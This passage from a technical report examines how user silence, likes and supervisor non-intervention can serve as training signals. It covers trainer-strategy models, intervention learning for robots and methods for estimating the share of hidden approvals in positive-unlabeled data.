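POPO did at least as well as the methods that penalize wrong answers, though its lead was small and disappeared on the last model. Its most prominent result was on the 2025 AIME competition with Qwen-Math 7B, where it scored 36.67% and GRPO scored 30.00%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

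The stabilizing parts improved scores. On the smallest Qwen model, the average over the 2025 AIME problems and a set of olympiad problems fell from 37.3 to 30.9 without the slowly moving copy, to 31.7 without the similarity term, and to 32.9 with equal weights for all correct answers. Another variant scored 30.7. Xu and Fang describe it as adding negative rollouts, but it reinforced wrong answers as if they were right. Its result shows that the checker's labels are useful, but does not test whether penalties would help.

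Other work explains why dropping the negatives can do so little harm. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) removes every answer that does not score above its group's average. With right-or-wrong rewards, the remaining update points, on average, in the same direction as the full one. This is because raising the probability of every sampled answer at once would, on average, change nothing, so raising the probability of the right answers also lowers that of the wrong ones. The later section on reinforcement learning covers how the choice of average affects training on likes.

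But mathematics is a much easier case than a like button. The checker examines every answer, so it keeps every correct answer and discards only wrong ones. In the report's notation, e(x) = 1, and training on successes moves the policy toward p(x). Correct answers are also plentiful, while likes are rare. If users saw eight answers to each prompt and liked 3% of answers independently, only 22% of the groups would contain a like. At Meta's rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% would.

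## The case for reading silence through the habits of the person giving feedback

The methods described so far treat every user's silence alike. The case for considering a user's habits is that people give feedback in different ways, so what silence is evidence of depends on the person. If a dog trainer gives treats and never scolds, the dog can infer from a withheld treat that it did something wrong. A learner whose driving instructor speaks only to correct mistakes can instead take silence as a sign that all is well.

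Most of the research concerns people deliberately training a virtual animal or supervising a robot. They could usually punish as well as reward, so in this section silence means doing neither.

### A model of reward, punishment and silence

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues set out a model of these habits in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), and Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) developed it further in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*. The learner faces a situation and takes an action, which together make up the response x. The action is correct (y = 1) if it is the one the trainer wants in that situation. The trainer judges the action and gets it wrong with probability ε. A trainer who thinks the action was correct stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise rewards it. A trainer who thinks it was wrong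 stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise punishes it. Silence can therefore follow from either judgment:

P(silence | y=1) = (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−

P(silence | y=0) = εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

By Bayes' rule, silence multiplies the odds that the action was correct by the probability of silence after a correct action divided by the probability of silence after an incorrect one. The table shows the result for four kinds of trainer, with ε = 0.05.

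| Strategy | μ+ | μ− | Silence after a correct action | Silence after a wrong action | Odds of "correct" multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 6.1 |
| Inactive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |

Suppose the learner thinks an action is as likely to be right as wrong. Silence from a reward-focused trainer lowers the probability that it was right from 50% to 14%, and silence from a punishment-focused trainer raises it to 86%. Silence from a balanced or inactive trainer leaves it at 50%.

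The trainer's strategy affects only the meaning of silence. A reward multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 here, and a punishment divides them by 19, whatever μ+ and μ− are. If a trainer rewarded everything that seemed right and never punished, silence would divide the odds by 19, just as a punishment does.

The running example of the like button fits this model. The button cannot record disapproval, so μ− = 1. If people make no errors and record 5% of their approvals, μ+ = 0.95, and silence multiplies the odds of approval by 0.95. That lowers a 60% chance of approval to 58.8%, as before. When ε = 0, the propensity e(x) is 1 − μ+. Since μ+ is the same for every correct action, the model in effect assumes SCAR within each person, while allowing people to differ.

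### Learning with a known or unknown strategy

Loftin and colleagues built two learning algorithms on this model. Strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL) requires the developer to specify μ+ and μ−. In each situation, it starts by treating every action as equally likely to be correct. It tries the action that currently looks best, observes the trainer's response and updates all the probabilities by Bayes' rule. With four possible actions, one silence from the reward-focused trainer in the table lowers the probability that the attempted action is correct from 25% to 5% and raises the probability for each of the other three to about 32%.

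Inferring SABL (I-SABL) doesn't need to know the trainer's strategy in advance, because explicit feedback in some situations can reveal it. Suppose a trainer has rewarded the same action in the same situation nine times out of ten. The action is almost certainly correct, so the trainer seems to stay silent after about 10% of correct actions. If the learner also tried other actions in that situation and got silence nine times out of ten, μ− is probably about 0.9. The learner can then apply these estimates to a situation where it has never received explicit feedback. A single silence there is six-to-one evidence against the action it tried.

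In practice, I-SABL estimates the strategy and the desired behavior together. It starts with a random guess about the behavior and works out how well each possible strategy would explain the feedback if the guess were right. It then revises the guess and repeats the process until the guess stops changing. For each situation, the revision picks the action with the highest value of

(n₊ − n₋) · ln((1 − ε)/ε) + w · n₀,

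where n₊, n₋ and n₀ count the rewards, punishments and silences that followed that action. The weight w is the average, over the plausible strategies, of the logarithm of the factor in the table's last column. With ε = 0.05, each reward adds 2.94 and each punishment subtracts 2.94. If the history points clearly to the reward-focused strategy, w is about −1.8, so a silence counts against an action about 60% as much as a punishment does. Early in training many strategies are still plausible, their logarithms partly cancel, and silence has little effect.

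### How people trained a virtual dog

To find out which strategies people use, Loftin and colleagues ran online studies in which participants taught a virtual dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog ran in one of four directions. Participants could press one key to reward the dog, another to punish it, or do nothing. They ended the session when they thought the dog had learned the task or couldn't learn any more.

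The volunteers came from a university and from online dog-training communities. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk also took part and earned a bonus if the learner reached 90% accuracy. Some of these workers saw a learner that looked like a robot, a snake or an arrow. A session counted as balanced if the participant gave explicit feedback on more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the wrong ones, as reward-focused if they did so only for the correct actions, and so on.

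| Strategy | Volunteer sessions | Mechanical Turk sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

The second column combines the three Mechanical Turk studies that varied the learner's appearance, and leaves out sessions in which the learner never reached 50% accuracy. Appearance made no significant difference to strategy, but in the larger of the two volunteer studies, people who had trained dogs were more likely to rely on rewards alone, as many dog trainers recommend. So the meaning of silence in these studies depended heavily on where the participants came from.

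The cutoff of one half hides some variation within each group. A trainer who ignores 40% of correct actions and 10% of wrong ones counts as balanced, but with ε = 0.05, that trainer's silence still multiplies the odds that an action was correct by about 3.3.

In the larger volunteer study, SABL mastered all 12 situations in 53% of sessions. Two simpler learners scored each reward as +1 and each punishment as −1, then chose the action with the highest average. The one that ignored silence mastered all 12 situations in 17% of sessions, and the one that counted silence as zero did so in 19%.

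This result is not strong support for reading silence, because SABL ignored silence too. Loftin and colleagues had set μ+ and μ− to the same value, which makes silence uninformative. SABL's advantage must have come from how it handled explicit feedback. It treated rewards and punishments as evidence about which action was correct instead of as quantities to maximize. If a participant pressed several keys after one action, it used only the last, so people could fix their mistakes.

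The second volunteer study is a better test because it compared I-SABL with SABL, which still ignored silence. I-SABL mastered the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two took about equally long to get half or three-quarters of the situations right, and I-SABL did better only after that, as expected if it first needs explicit feedback to work out the trainer's strategy. The participants were unusually well suited to the method, since most had trained dogs and about three-quarters of the sessions began with a reward-focused strategy. I-SABL would probably have gained much less with the Mechanical Turk workers, who reacted to most actions, both correct and incorrect.

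### What happens if the learner assumes the wrong strategy

Loftin and colleagues also used simulated trainers, whose true strategies they knew. The learner had to work out which of 192 behaviors the trainer wanted in a grid of squares with different goals and obstacles. The table shows the average number of steps before it identified the right one.

| Trainer's strategy | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
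|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | usually failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | usually failed | 51 |

With the one-sided trainers, ignoring silence more than doubled the time the learner needed, but it eventually identified the behavior. When it assumed the opposite strategy, it usually never did, because it counted each silence after a wrong action as evidence that the action was right. Ignoring silence is therefore much safer than guessing when a developer can't tell which strategy a person follows. I-SABL performed nearly as well as SABL with the right assumption in two of the three cases, but its task was fairly easy because the simulated trainers followed its model exactly and it had only three strategies to choose between.

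In the larger volunteer study, trainers changed strategy between the first and second halves of 15% of sessions. The most common change was from rewards alone to a mixture of rewards and punishments, perhaps because mistakes stood out more once the dog was mostly right. One participant reported rewarding every correct response at first and only occasional ones later, while ignoring mistakes throughout. Silence after a correct action would then become more common over time, but I-SABL assumes that μ+ stays the same for the whole session.

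### Telling people what their silence will mean

A developer could try to remove the ambiguity by telling people how the system will interpret their silence. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested this in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015). They showed 26 volunteers videos of Pac-Man. The volunteers pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one, and on average they were silent for 30% of the actions.

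Every volunteer first judged two videos without any guidance about silence, then judged mirror images of the same videos, so that the moves were equivalent but looked new. Before this second round, half the volunteers were told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake. They were asked to press "bad" whenever it could have done better and "correct" only when they were sure it had made the best move. The other half were told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. They were asked to press "correct" for reasonably good moves and "bad" only for serious mistakes.

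A reinforcement learning agent then learned the game from its own score and used the judgments to guide its choice of moves. The algorithm assumes that each judgment is right 70% of the time, so one "correct" raises the probability that a move is good from 50% to 70%, and a second raises it to 84%. The table shows the agent's average score over 1,000 games on two boards.

| Source of the judgments | Board 2 | Board 3 |
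|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no guidance about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

The volunteers did better than the simulated teacher, which knew only one way of winning and marked other good moves as bad. Guidance about silence didn't help, and telling them that silence meant "good" removed most of their advantage over the simulated teacher. One possible reason is that this instruction asked them to press "bad" for any move that wasn't the best, so they may have discouraged adequate moves.

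Cederborg and colleagues then varied how the agent interpreted silence. Counting it as "good" worked best, even when the feedback came from people who had been told that silence meant "bad". Perhaps people naturally stay silent when they are satisfied and find the habit hard to change.

But Cederborg and colleagues point out that the advantage of reading silence as "good" could come largely from the high share of good moves in the videos. This share plays the role of the class prior α. Their agent did significantly better when every move in the videos was labeled good than when every move was labeled bad. The experimenters had played the recorded games themselves, so the moves were much better than random ones, and an agent that favors moves it has seen over those it hasn't will benefit whatever the teacher meant. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of the teachers' habits.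 Cederborg and colleagues suggest tailoring the interpretation to each teacher, since silence might mean "acceptable" from one, "bad" from another and nothing useful from a third.

### Feedback that fades as the learner improves

The meaning of even one person's silence can change over time, because people judge a learner against what they have come to expect from it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Participants watched a virtual dog walk to a goal and rated each step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats), with "do nothing" at zero. The dog's first two walks were bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. On the third walk, every group saw the same "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden squares but wasn't the shortest.

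| First two walks | Mean rating of the third walk's first step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step thus earned a reward or a punishment depending on whether it was an improvement. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage of an action, which is the action's value minus the average value of what the learner currently does in that situation. Suppose the right action is worth 10 and the only alternative is worth 0. If the learner chooses the right action half of the time, its advantage is 5. At 90% the advantage is 1, and at 99% it is 0.1. A trainer who gives feedback this way gradually stops rewarding the action as the learner adopts it. Silence may then mean that the action was as good as the trainer expected, although early in training the same trainer's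 silence after the same action would have been a bad sign.

Their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), doesn't try to interpret silence. After each action, it changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

(feedback) · ∇ ln π(x),

where ∇ ln π(x) is the direction that makes the action more likely. Silence is feedback of zero, so it changes nothing, and a trainer can stop rewarding a learned action without undoing it.

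MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER, an earlier method that learns to predict the size of the feedback and picks the action with the highest predicted value. One of the researchers trained a small wheeled robot with both methods. COACH learned five behaviors in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget them. In one test, the trainer taught the robot to stay still near a ball by giving many quick rewards, then later gave it one more reward for staying. That reward was so much smaller than the earlier ones that TAMER lowered its prediction for staying, and the robot drove off.

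A company that trains on likes could run into a similar problem. Suppose users approve of 60% of an assistant's answers and like 5% of the ones they approve of, so 3% of all answers get a like. The assistant then improves until users approve of 80%, but they have come to expect good answers and like only 3% of the ones they approve of. The like rate falls to 2.4%. A developer who trains a reward model on the combined data from both periods would teach it that the older, worse answers were better. MacGlashan and colleagues mention an early program that learned from many people's feedback in an online chat room and also had trouble with feedback that diminished over time.

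### When a supervisor lets the robot carry on

In robotics, a supervisor often sits ready to take over the controls. Many methods learn only from the moments when the supervisor steps in. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) also use data from the rest of the time, assuming that a supervisor who doesn't intervene considers the robot's behavior good enough.

Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, divides the recording into three parts. The steps the robot takes while the supervisor leaves it alone count as good enough, except for the last few before a takeover, which count as bad. The steps the supervisor takes after that are examples to copy. Written as a score r(x) with a threshold of zero, the losses for the robot's own steps are

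max(0, −r(x)) for steps that count as good enough, and max(0, r(x)) for steps that count as bad.

A step that is good enough incurs no penalty as long as its score is above zero. This makes silence a weaker signal than a reward, because the method never pushes an unremarkable step's score above that of a step the supervisor might have liked more.

Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a model car learning to drive around a corner and counted the last 15 steps (about 3 meters of driving) before each takeover as bad. They compared it with HG-DAgger, which learned only from the supervisor's own driving.

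| | Supervisor's steps needed to avoid collisions | Total steps needed | Jerkiness of the final steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-intervention counts as approval | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Takeovers only | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

When trained on takeovers alone, the car began avoiding collisions sooner but drove jerkily and weaved, because most of its examples were emergency corrections. The uneventful stretches showed it what normal driving looks like. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues could adjust how readily the supervisor stepped in, and the car learned badly if the supervisor almost never did. They acknowledge that the method also needs someone who stays alert and applies a consistent standard.

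Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision to intervene more explicitly. The supervisor compares the action they would take with what they expect the robot to do, and takes over if the difference is worth the trouble:

P(intervene) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − cost of intervening).

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which turns any number into a probability. The cost term determines how informative silence is. Suppose the supervisor's own action would be better than the robot's by 2 in a risky situation and by 0 in a safe one. At a cost of 1, the supervisor stays silent 16% of the time in the risky situation and 84% of the time in the safe one, so silence is about five-to-one evidence of safety. At a cost of 3, the figures are 84% and nearly 100%, so silence is only weak evidence of safety.

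The formula contains the action the supervisor expects because the supervisor has to decide whether to stay silent before seeing what the robot does. Silence therefore reflects the supervisor's trust in the robot more than their judgment of the particular action, and someone who overestimates the robot will stay silent while it makes a mistake. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people can accurately predict what the robot will do, and list this assumption as a limitation.

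On a real robot arm fitting an octagonal block through a matching hole, their method reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while methods without an explicit model of interventions barely improved. In a study with ten people, it also predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network. Its simulated results are less convincing, because the simulated supervisors decided when to intervene using the same formula the learner assumed.

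More recent data contradicts part of this account. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising simulated robots on three tasks, about 200,000 steps in all, and trained a strong reference policy for each task to estimate how good every action was. The robot's actions were almost equally good when people stepped in and when they didn't. Its recent progress did differ, as people tended to take over after the robot had stopped making progress or had begun to lose ground.

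If this holds more widely, a missing intervention is poor evidence about the single action it accompanies. It is better evidence that the robot still seemed to be making progress over a stretch of behavior. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor on this principle. It becomes more likely to intervene when progress over the last several steps falls below a threshold. It ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as real users did, while a simulated supervisor that reacted to individual bad actions agreed less well with users. The team's learning method uses interventions as hints about what to explore and does not treat their absence as evidence.

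### Users who are not trying to teach

These studies all involve people who knew they were training or supervising something, and none tests the idea on the logs of a consumer product. The mathematics doesn't require an intention to teach, only that a person's silence be more common after bad responses than after good ones, or the reverse. But for most users of a chat assistant, that difference is tiny. The volunteers in the Pac-Man study were silent 30% of the time, whereas users of deployed assistants are silent at least 97% of the time. Nearly all of these users would count as inactive in the dog-training studies, where only 1% or 2% of sessions did.

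Learning each user's habits is also harder. I-SABL can infer a strategy because the same 12 situations keep coming back, so it can eventually learn from rewards which action is correct and then interpret the silences that follow that action. Users of an assistant rarely ask the same question twice. If a user approves of 24 answers and has a 5% chance of recording each approval, there is a 29% chance that they leave no likes and look the same in the log as someone who never uses the button. Even when a user leaves a few likes, the developer can't separate how often they approve from how often they record their approval, which is also true of the log as a whole.

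Frequent likers are an exception. If a user likes 75% of all answers, they must record at least 75% of their approvals, since they can't approve of more than 100% of answers. Silence from that user therefore cuts the odds of approval to at most a quarter of their previous value, even if the developer doesn't know α. For a user who likes 3% of answers, the same reasoning guarantees only a 3% reduction.

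A developer could give more weight to silences from frequent likers, but this would make the reward model depend heavily on an unusual group. Suppose 2% of users record 90% of their approvals and everyone else records 1% of theirs. If all users are equally active and equally satisfied, the 2% already supply about 65% of the likes. With the new weighting, they would also supply nearly all of the informative silences, and their tastes may differ from those of other users.

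The same person can also have opposite habits in different channels. The developers studied by Nam and colleagues were closer to punishment-focused in their typed messages, of which about 7% were negative and 1% positive. If 60% of the answers were satisfactory, and developers criticized only bad answers and praised only good ones, a neutral message would follow 98% of the good answers and 83% of the bad ones. A neutral message would then raise the chance of approval from 60% to about 64%, while a missing like lowers it slightly. A system that combines several kinds of feedback needs separate silence rates for each.

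Habits can also shift during a conversation. Candon (2025) notes in *Towards Better Robot Learners* that how people want to collaborate with a robot can vary even within a single interaction. A fixed pair of rates per user would miss these shifts, as well as any tendency to react to some kinds of good answer more than others.

The approach probably transfers best to products in which the user supervises the work. Someone watching a coding agent edit their files has a reason to stop it when it goes wrong, much like the person at a robot's controls, so letting it continue is some evidence that the work looks acceptable. But many users start a long task and do something else until it finishes. They won't interrupt no matter what the agent does, so a developer would need to know whether the user was watching before counting silence as approval.

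## Can the share of hidden approvals be known?

A developer needs a value for α to correct for hidden approvals, but not to rank responses by their chance of a like. The case for correcting therefore depends on whether anyone can find α. Even if SCAR holds, a log of likes and silence only limits α to a range, which can be very wide.

Suppose the 10,000 responses in the running example include 5,000 of kind A and 5,000 of kind B. Of the 300 likes, 210 went to A and 90 to B. Under SCAR the likes are a random sample of all approvals, so kind A makes up 70% of approvals but only 50% of responses. So α can be at most 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. A higher α would require more than 5,000 approved responses of kind A, and only 5,000 exist. α must also be at least 0.03, because people approved of all 300 responses they liked. Every value in between fits the log equally well.

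| α | Label frequency c | Approve of A | Approve of B | Hidden approvals among the silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100% | 4.2% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 10% | 42% | 18% | 28% |
| 0.60 | 5% | 84% | 36% | 59% |
| 0.71 | 4.2% | 100% | 43% | 71% |

People approve of A 7/3 times as often as B in every row, so the ranking is certain. The level of the scores and the meaning of silence remain uncertain. In the first row all silence is disapproval, while in the last row most of it is hidden approval.

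With more kinds of response, the upper limit is the smallest value, over all kinds, of

(share of all responses) / (share of approvals).

*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) explains why the data can't exclude lower values. If a division of the responses into approved and unsatisfactory fits the log, we can reclassify some of the approved ones as unsatisfactory and it will still fit, as long as we keep the mix of kinds among the approved ones the same. This is because nobody has a sample of unsatisfactory responses to compare the new division with.

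### When the upper limit equals α

Most estimators of α return the upper limit, which is correct only under a further assumption. Suppose the true α is 0.6, so 4,000 responses are unsatisfactory, 800 of kind A and 3,200 of kind B. Together, the 800 A responses and 343 of the B responses have the same 70:30 mix as the approvals. Nothing in the log distinguishes these 1,143 responses from approved ones, so the estimators count them as approved and return 0.71.

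Let ρ be the largest share of the unsatisfactory responses that can form such a copy of the approvals, here 1,143/4,000 or 0.29. Then

upper limit = α + (1 − α)ρ.

The weakest common assumption that makes the two equal is irreducibility, which Blanchard, Lee and Scott introduced in 2010. It states that ρ = 0, meaning that the distribution of unsatisfactory responses is not a mixture that includes the distribution of approved ones.

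The survey by Bekker and Davis lists three stronger assumptions. The strongest is that satisfactory and unsatisfactory responses never overlap. The second is weaker and requires only that some region, defined by a few attributes, contain only satisfactory responses. For example, everyone who asked for a unit conversion might be happy with the result. The weakest also requires such a region but allows any function of the response to define it.

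Irreducibility can hold even if no such region exists. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two bell curves with different averages, where the positives are at least as spread out as the negatives. Both classes occur everywhere, but the ratio of negatives to positives approaches zero far out in one tail. An estimator would have to rely on the few examples there, so it may need an enormous amount of data.

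For likes, the assumption means that some kind of response satisfies practically everyone. Otherwise the upper limit is too high, because Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023) prove in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* that α divided by the upper limit equals the highest approval probability of any kind of response. In the example, this is the approval probability of kind A, 0.6/0.714 or 84%, and the estimate of α is 19% too high. Zhu and colleagues doubt that the assumption holds in marketing, where a few facts about a customer never make a purchase certain. It is just as doubtful for chat assistants, because users want different things from the same answer.

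A developer can't easily check the assumption either. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* that checking it would require examples of the negative class. Thumbs-downs are such examples, but they come only from the few users who chose to give them.

Yao and colleagues reduce the error by finding a small region where negatives seem rarest relative to positives and counting everything in it as positive. This creates a region with only positives but misclassifies the few negatives there. In their example, the true share is 0.5, standard estimators return 0.7, and the new method returns 0.51. The improvement depends on finding a region with few negatives. With only kinds A and B, the developer would have to count all of A as satisfactory, and the estimate would fall only from 0.71 to 0.68.

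### How the estimators work

Under SCAR, the like rate in any group of responses is c times the share of the group that people approve of. It can't exceed c, and it equals c only if people approve of every response in the group. A developer can therefore estimate α by taking the highest like rate of any group as c and dividing the overall like rate by it. In the example, kind A has the highest like rate, 4.2%, so the estimate of α is 3/4.2, or 0.71.

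Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Estimating the Class Prior in Positive and Unlabeled Data*, automate this search with a method called TIcE:

1. Split the log into two parts.
2. On one part, grow a decision tree that repeatedly divides the responses by their attributes, looking for groups with many likes.
3. On the other part, calculate each group's like rate and subtract a margin for chance.
4. Take the highest result as c, or the overall like rate if that is higher.

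The split matters because a group chosen for its many likes probably got some of them by luck, and that luck won't carry over to the second part. TIcE repeats the process with different parts and averages the results. It then runs once more, using the first estimate of c to set a tighter margin.

On 11 datasets, TIcE's estimate of α was off by about 0.09 on average. But Bekker and Davis tested label frequencies between 10% and 90%, and users of chat assistants probably record far fewer of their approvals. With the recommended settings, TIcE subtracts a margin of about six standard errors, which lowers the like rate for kind A from 4.2% to about 2.7%, below the overall rate of 3%. TIcE would then return c = 3% and α = 1, which would mean that users approved of every response. With a million responses in the same proportions, it would return an α of about 0.75.

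Elkan and Noto's estimator, which averages the classifier's output over liked responses, does worse when approval is uncertain. In the example, the average is 0.7 × 4.2% + 0.3 × 1.8%, or about 3.5%, which gives α = 0.86. This is impossible under SCAR, where the upper limit is 0.71. An early estimator by du Plessis and Sugiyama also overestimated α when the classes overlapped, and its successor penalizes impossible values. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) credits this penalty with removing the systematic overestimation. The penalty would rule out 0.86 here, but it gives no reason to choose a value below 0.71.

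Language models turn a response into thousands of numbers, which makes groups based on a few attributes hard to find. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, let a neural network find the group instead. Their Best Bin Estimation (BBE) trains a classifier to separate known positives from the unlabeled pool. For each possible cutoff on the classifier's score, it then calculates, on held-out data,

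(share of the pool above the cutoff) / (share of known positives above the cutoff).

The estimate of α is this ratio at the cutoff that minimizes the ratio plus a margin for chance. If the classifier scores A above B, a cutoff between them gives 0.5/0.7 again. The classifier can be inaccurate overall, as long as it gives its highest scores to a group that contains almost no negatives. Negatives that score above the cutoff make the estimate too high by (1 − α) times the share of negatives above the cutoff, divided by the share of positives above it. In this example, the error is 0.4 × 0.2/0.7, or about 0.11.

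Rare likes are a problem for BBE too. With 300 held-out likes, 10,000 pool responses and 90% confidence, the margin is about 0.13 for a group that contains 70% of the likes. For a group that contains only 10% of the likes, the margin is about 0.9, so BBE can't use a small group of answers that please everyone.

Garg and colleagues also combined BBE with training in a method called (TED)ⁿ. In each pass through the data, the method estimates α, sets aside that share of the pool, starting with the highest scores, and trains the classifier with the rest as negatives. A better classifier gives a better estimate of α, which improves the next round of training. The table shows the average errors in α on four tasks where the true value was 0.5.

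| Task | (TED)ⁿ | BBE | Elkan and Noto | TIcE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, five classes against five | 0.026 | 0.091 | 0.192 | 0.251 |
| Dogs against cats | 0.078 | 0.176 | 0.226 | 0.286 |
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 against 5–9 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.080 | 0.056 |
| Positive against negative film reviews | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.120 | – |

The middle two columns overstate performance, because Garg and colleagues used the true labels to decide when to stop training those classifiers. On the photographs, (TED)ⁿ also classified 82.7% of the images correctly without being given α, compared with 77.2% for Kiryo and colleagues' clamped method, which was given the true α.

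The estimators suit these tasks much better than they suit likes. A photograph either shows a dog or doesn't, so a good classifier can find a group of photographs that almost all show dogs. With likes, a classifier may have no such group to find, because there may be no answers that satisfy everyone.

All these estimates also rely on SCAR. Suppose everyone approves of the goodbye messages that drew extra hearts at Meta and records 10% of those approvals, while c is 5% overall. The highest like rate is 10%, so the estimate of α, meant as an upper limit, is 0.3, half the true value. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) uses Elkan and Noto's estimate to find statements that need fact-checking, which carries a similar risk because annotators tend to mark only the clearest cases. The method assumes that combining several annotators makes up for this.

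Accidental likes push the estimate the other way. If 10% of the likes in the two-kind example were accidentally given to unsatisfactory responses, the share of likes on A would fall from 70% to 65% and the upper limit would rise to 0.77. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) allows for such errors, but only by also assuming that the distribution of satisfactory responses does not contain the distribution of unsatisfactory ones as a component.

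### Estimating α for recommendations

Recommender systems face the same problem with clicks and purchases. In *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Implicit Feedback via Weakly Supervised Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to the common practice of sampling items that a user hasn't interacted with and treating them as negatives. Their method, PURL, needs no negative samples. (Xu and Denil's Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning is a different method with the same acronym.) Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PURL is unbiased only if the estimate of α is accurate. They estimate α by minimizing a transport cost between the positive and unlabeled samples. PURL improved recommendations on three real-world datasets.

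Optimal transport matches two sets of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. In partial transport, only part of one set has to be matched. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive–Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses partial transport to audit language models that judge other models' answers. It matches a fraction of the unchecked judgments to verified ones and treats a weak match as a sign that the judge may be biased.

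In the two-kind example, a developer can match the approvals to as much as 71% of the pool without moving anything from one kind to the other. Beyond that, kind A runs out, some of its approvals have to go to B, and the transport cost rises. The transport cost therefore shows the upper limit on α, but not how far below that limit α is. Better recommendations are only indirect evidence that the estimate of α was accurate, since a recommender can rank items well with the wrong α.

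Two other transport methods take α as given. *Dynamic Neural Optimal Transport for Subset Alignment* (2026) uses the known value in tests on 20 datasets. *Take It or Leave It* (2026) fixes the share of the pool to match and studies which examples to leave out. A uniform rule worked fairly well under SCAR. When the chance of a label depended on x, the same rule accepted more negatives and missed positives of the kinds that rarely got labels. So a method given the right α can still pick the wrong responses.

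### α changes as the policy improves

An accurate α can become outdated during reinforcement learning. Suppose training raises the share of satisfactory responses from 60% to 80%, but the developer keeps using 0.6. The corrected scores are then a quarter too low, and a classifier trained to accept 60 of every 100 new responses rejects at least 20 of the 80 good ones. As the policy improves, the reward model marks more good responses as bad. Xu and Denil's method is vulnerable to this problem because it uses a fixed α.

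(TED)ⁿ updates α throughout training, but Garg and colleagues tested it on images and text in a fixed pool, so its estimate changes because the classifier improves. In *Positive unlabeled data and prior shift estimation*, Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre come closer to the drift problem by estimating α for a new unlabeled sample whose share of positives may differ from that of the original population. They use known positives and an unlabeled sample from the original population, and compare the distributions directly, without training a classifier for either population.

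Estimates of this kind usually assume that only the share of positives has changed, and that the positives look the same as before. A policy in training can easily break this assumption by learning a new kind of good answer. Suppose it now produces 30% A, 20% B and 50% of a new kind, C, which everyone likes. People approve of A and B as often as before, so the true α has risen from 0.60 to 0.82. If the developer compares the old likes with the new responses, the upper limit on α is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, so the estimate falls although α has risen. The reward model would also learn to score C near zero, whatever value of α the developer used, because none of the old likes went to C.

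Likes from the new log solve this particular problem. If users record 5% of their approvals, the like rate is 5% for C and 4.1% for the whole new log, which gives the correct α of 0.82. The calculation still works if users have become harder to impress and record only 3% of their approvals, as long as the drop is the same for every kind of answer and the developer doesn't mix old and new likes. But each new policy needs its own large log, because likes are rare.

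### Asking the silent users

A developer can also measure α directly. Bekker and Davis list three ways to obtain it: using domain knowledge, estimating it from the unlabeled data, and labeling a small dataset completely. For a chat assistant, the developer would build the labeled dataset by randomly sampling responses that got no feedback and asking the people who received them whether they were satisfied.

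Suppose 400 people answer and 55% of them were satisfied. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45/400) = 0.049,

or about 5 percentage points. Since likes make up 3% of the log, α is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.55, or 0.56, with a range of 0.52 to 0.61. The label frequency c is then between 4.9% and 5.8%. The log alone allowed any α from 0.03 to 0.71, so 400 answers remove most of the uncertainty. This calculation doesn't need SCAR or irreducibility, and the developer can repeat the survey whenever the policy changes substantially. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers.

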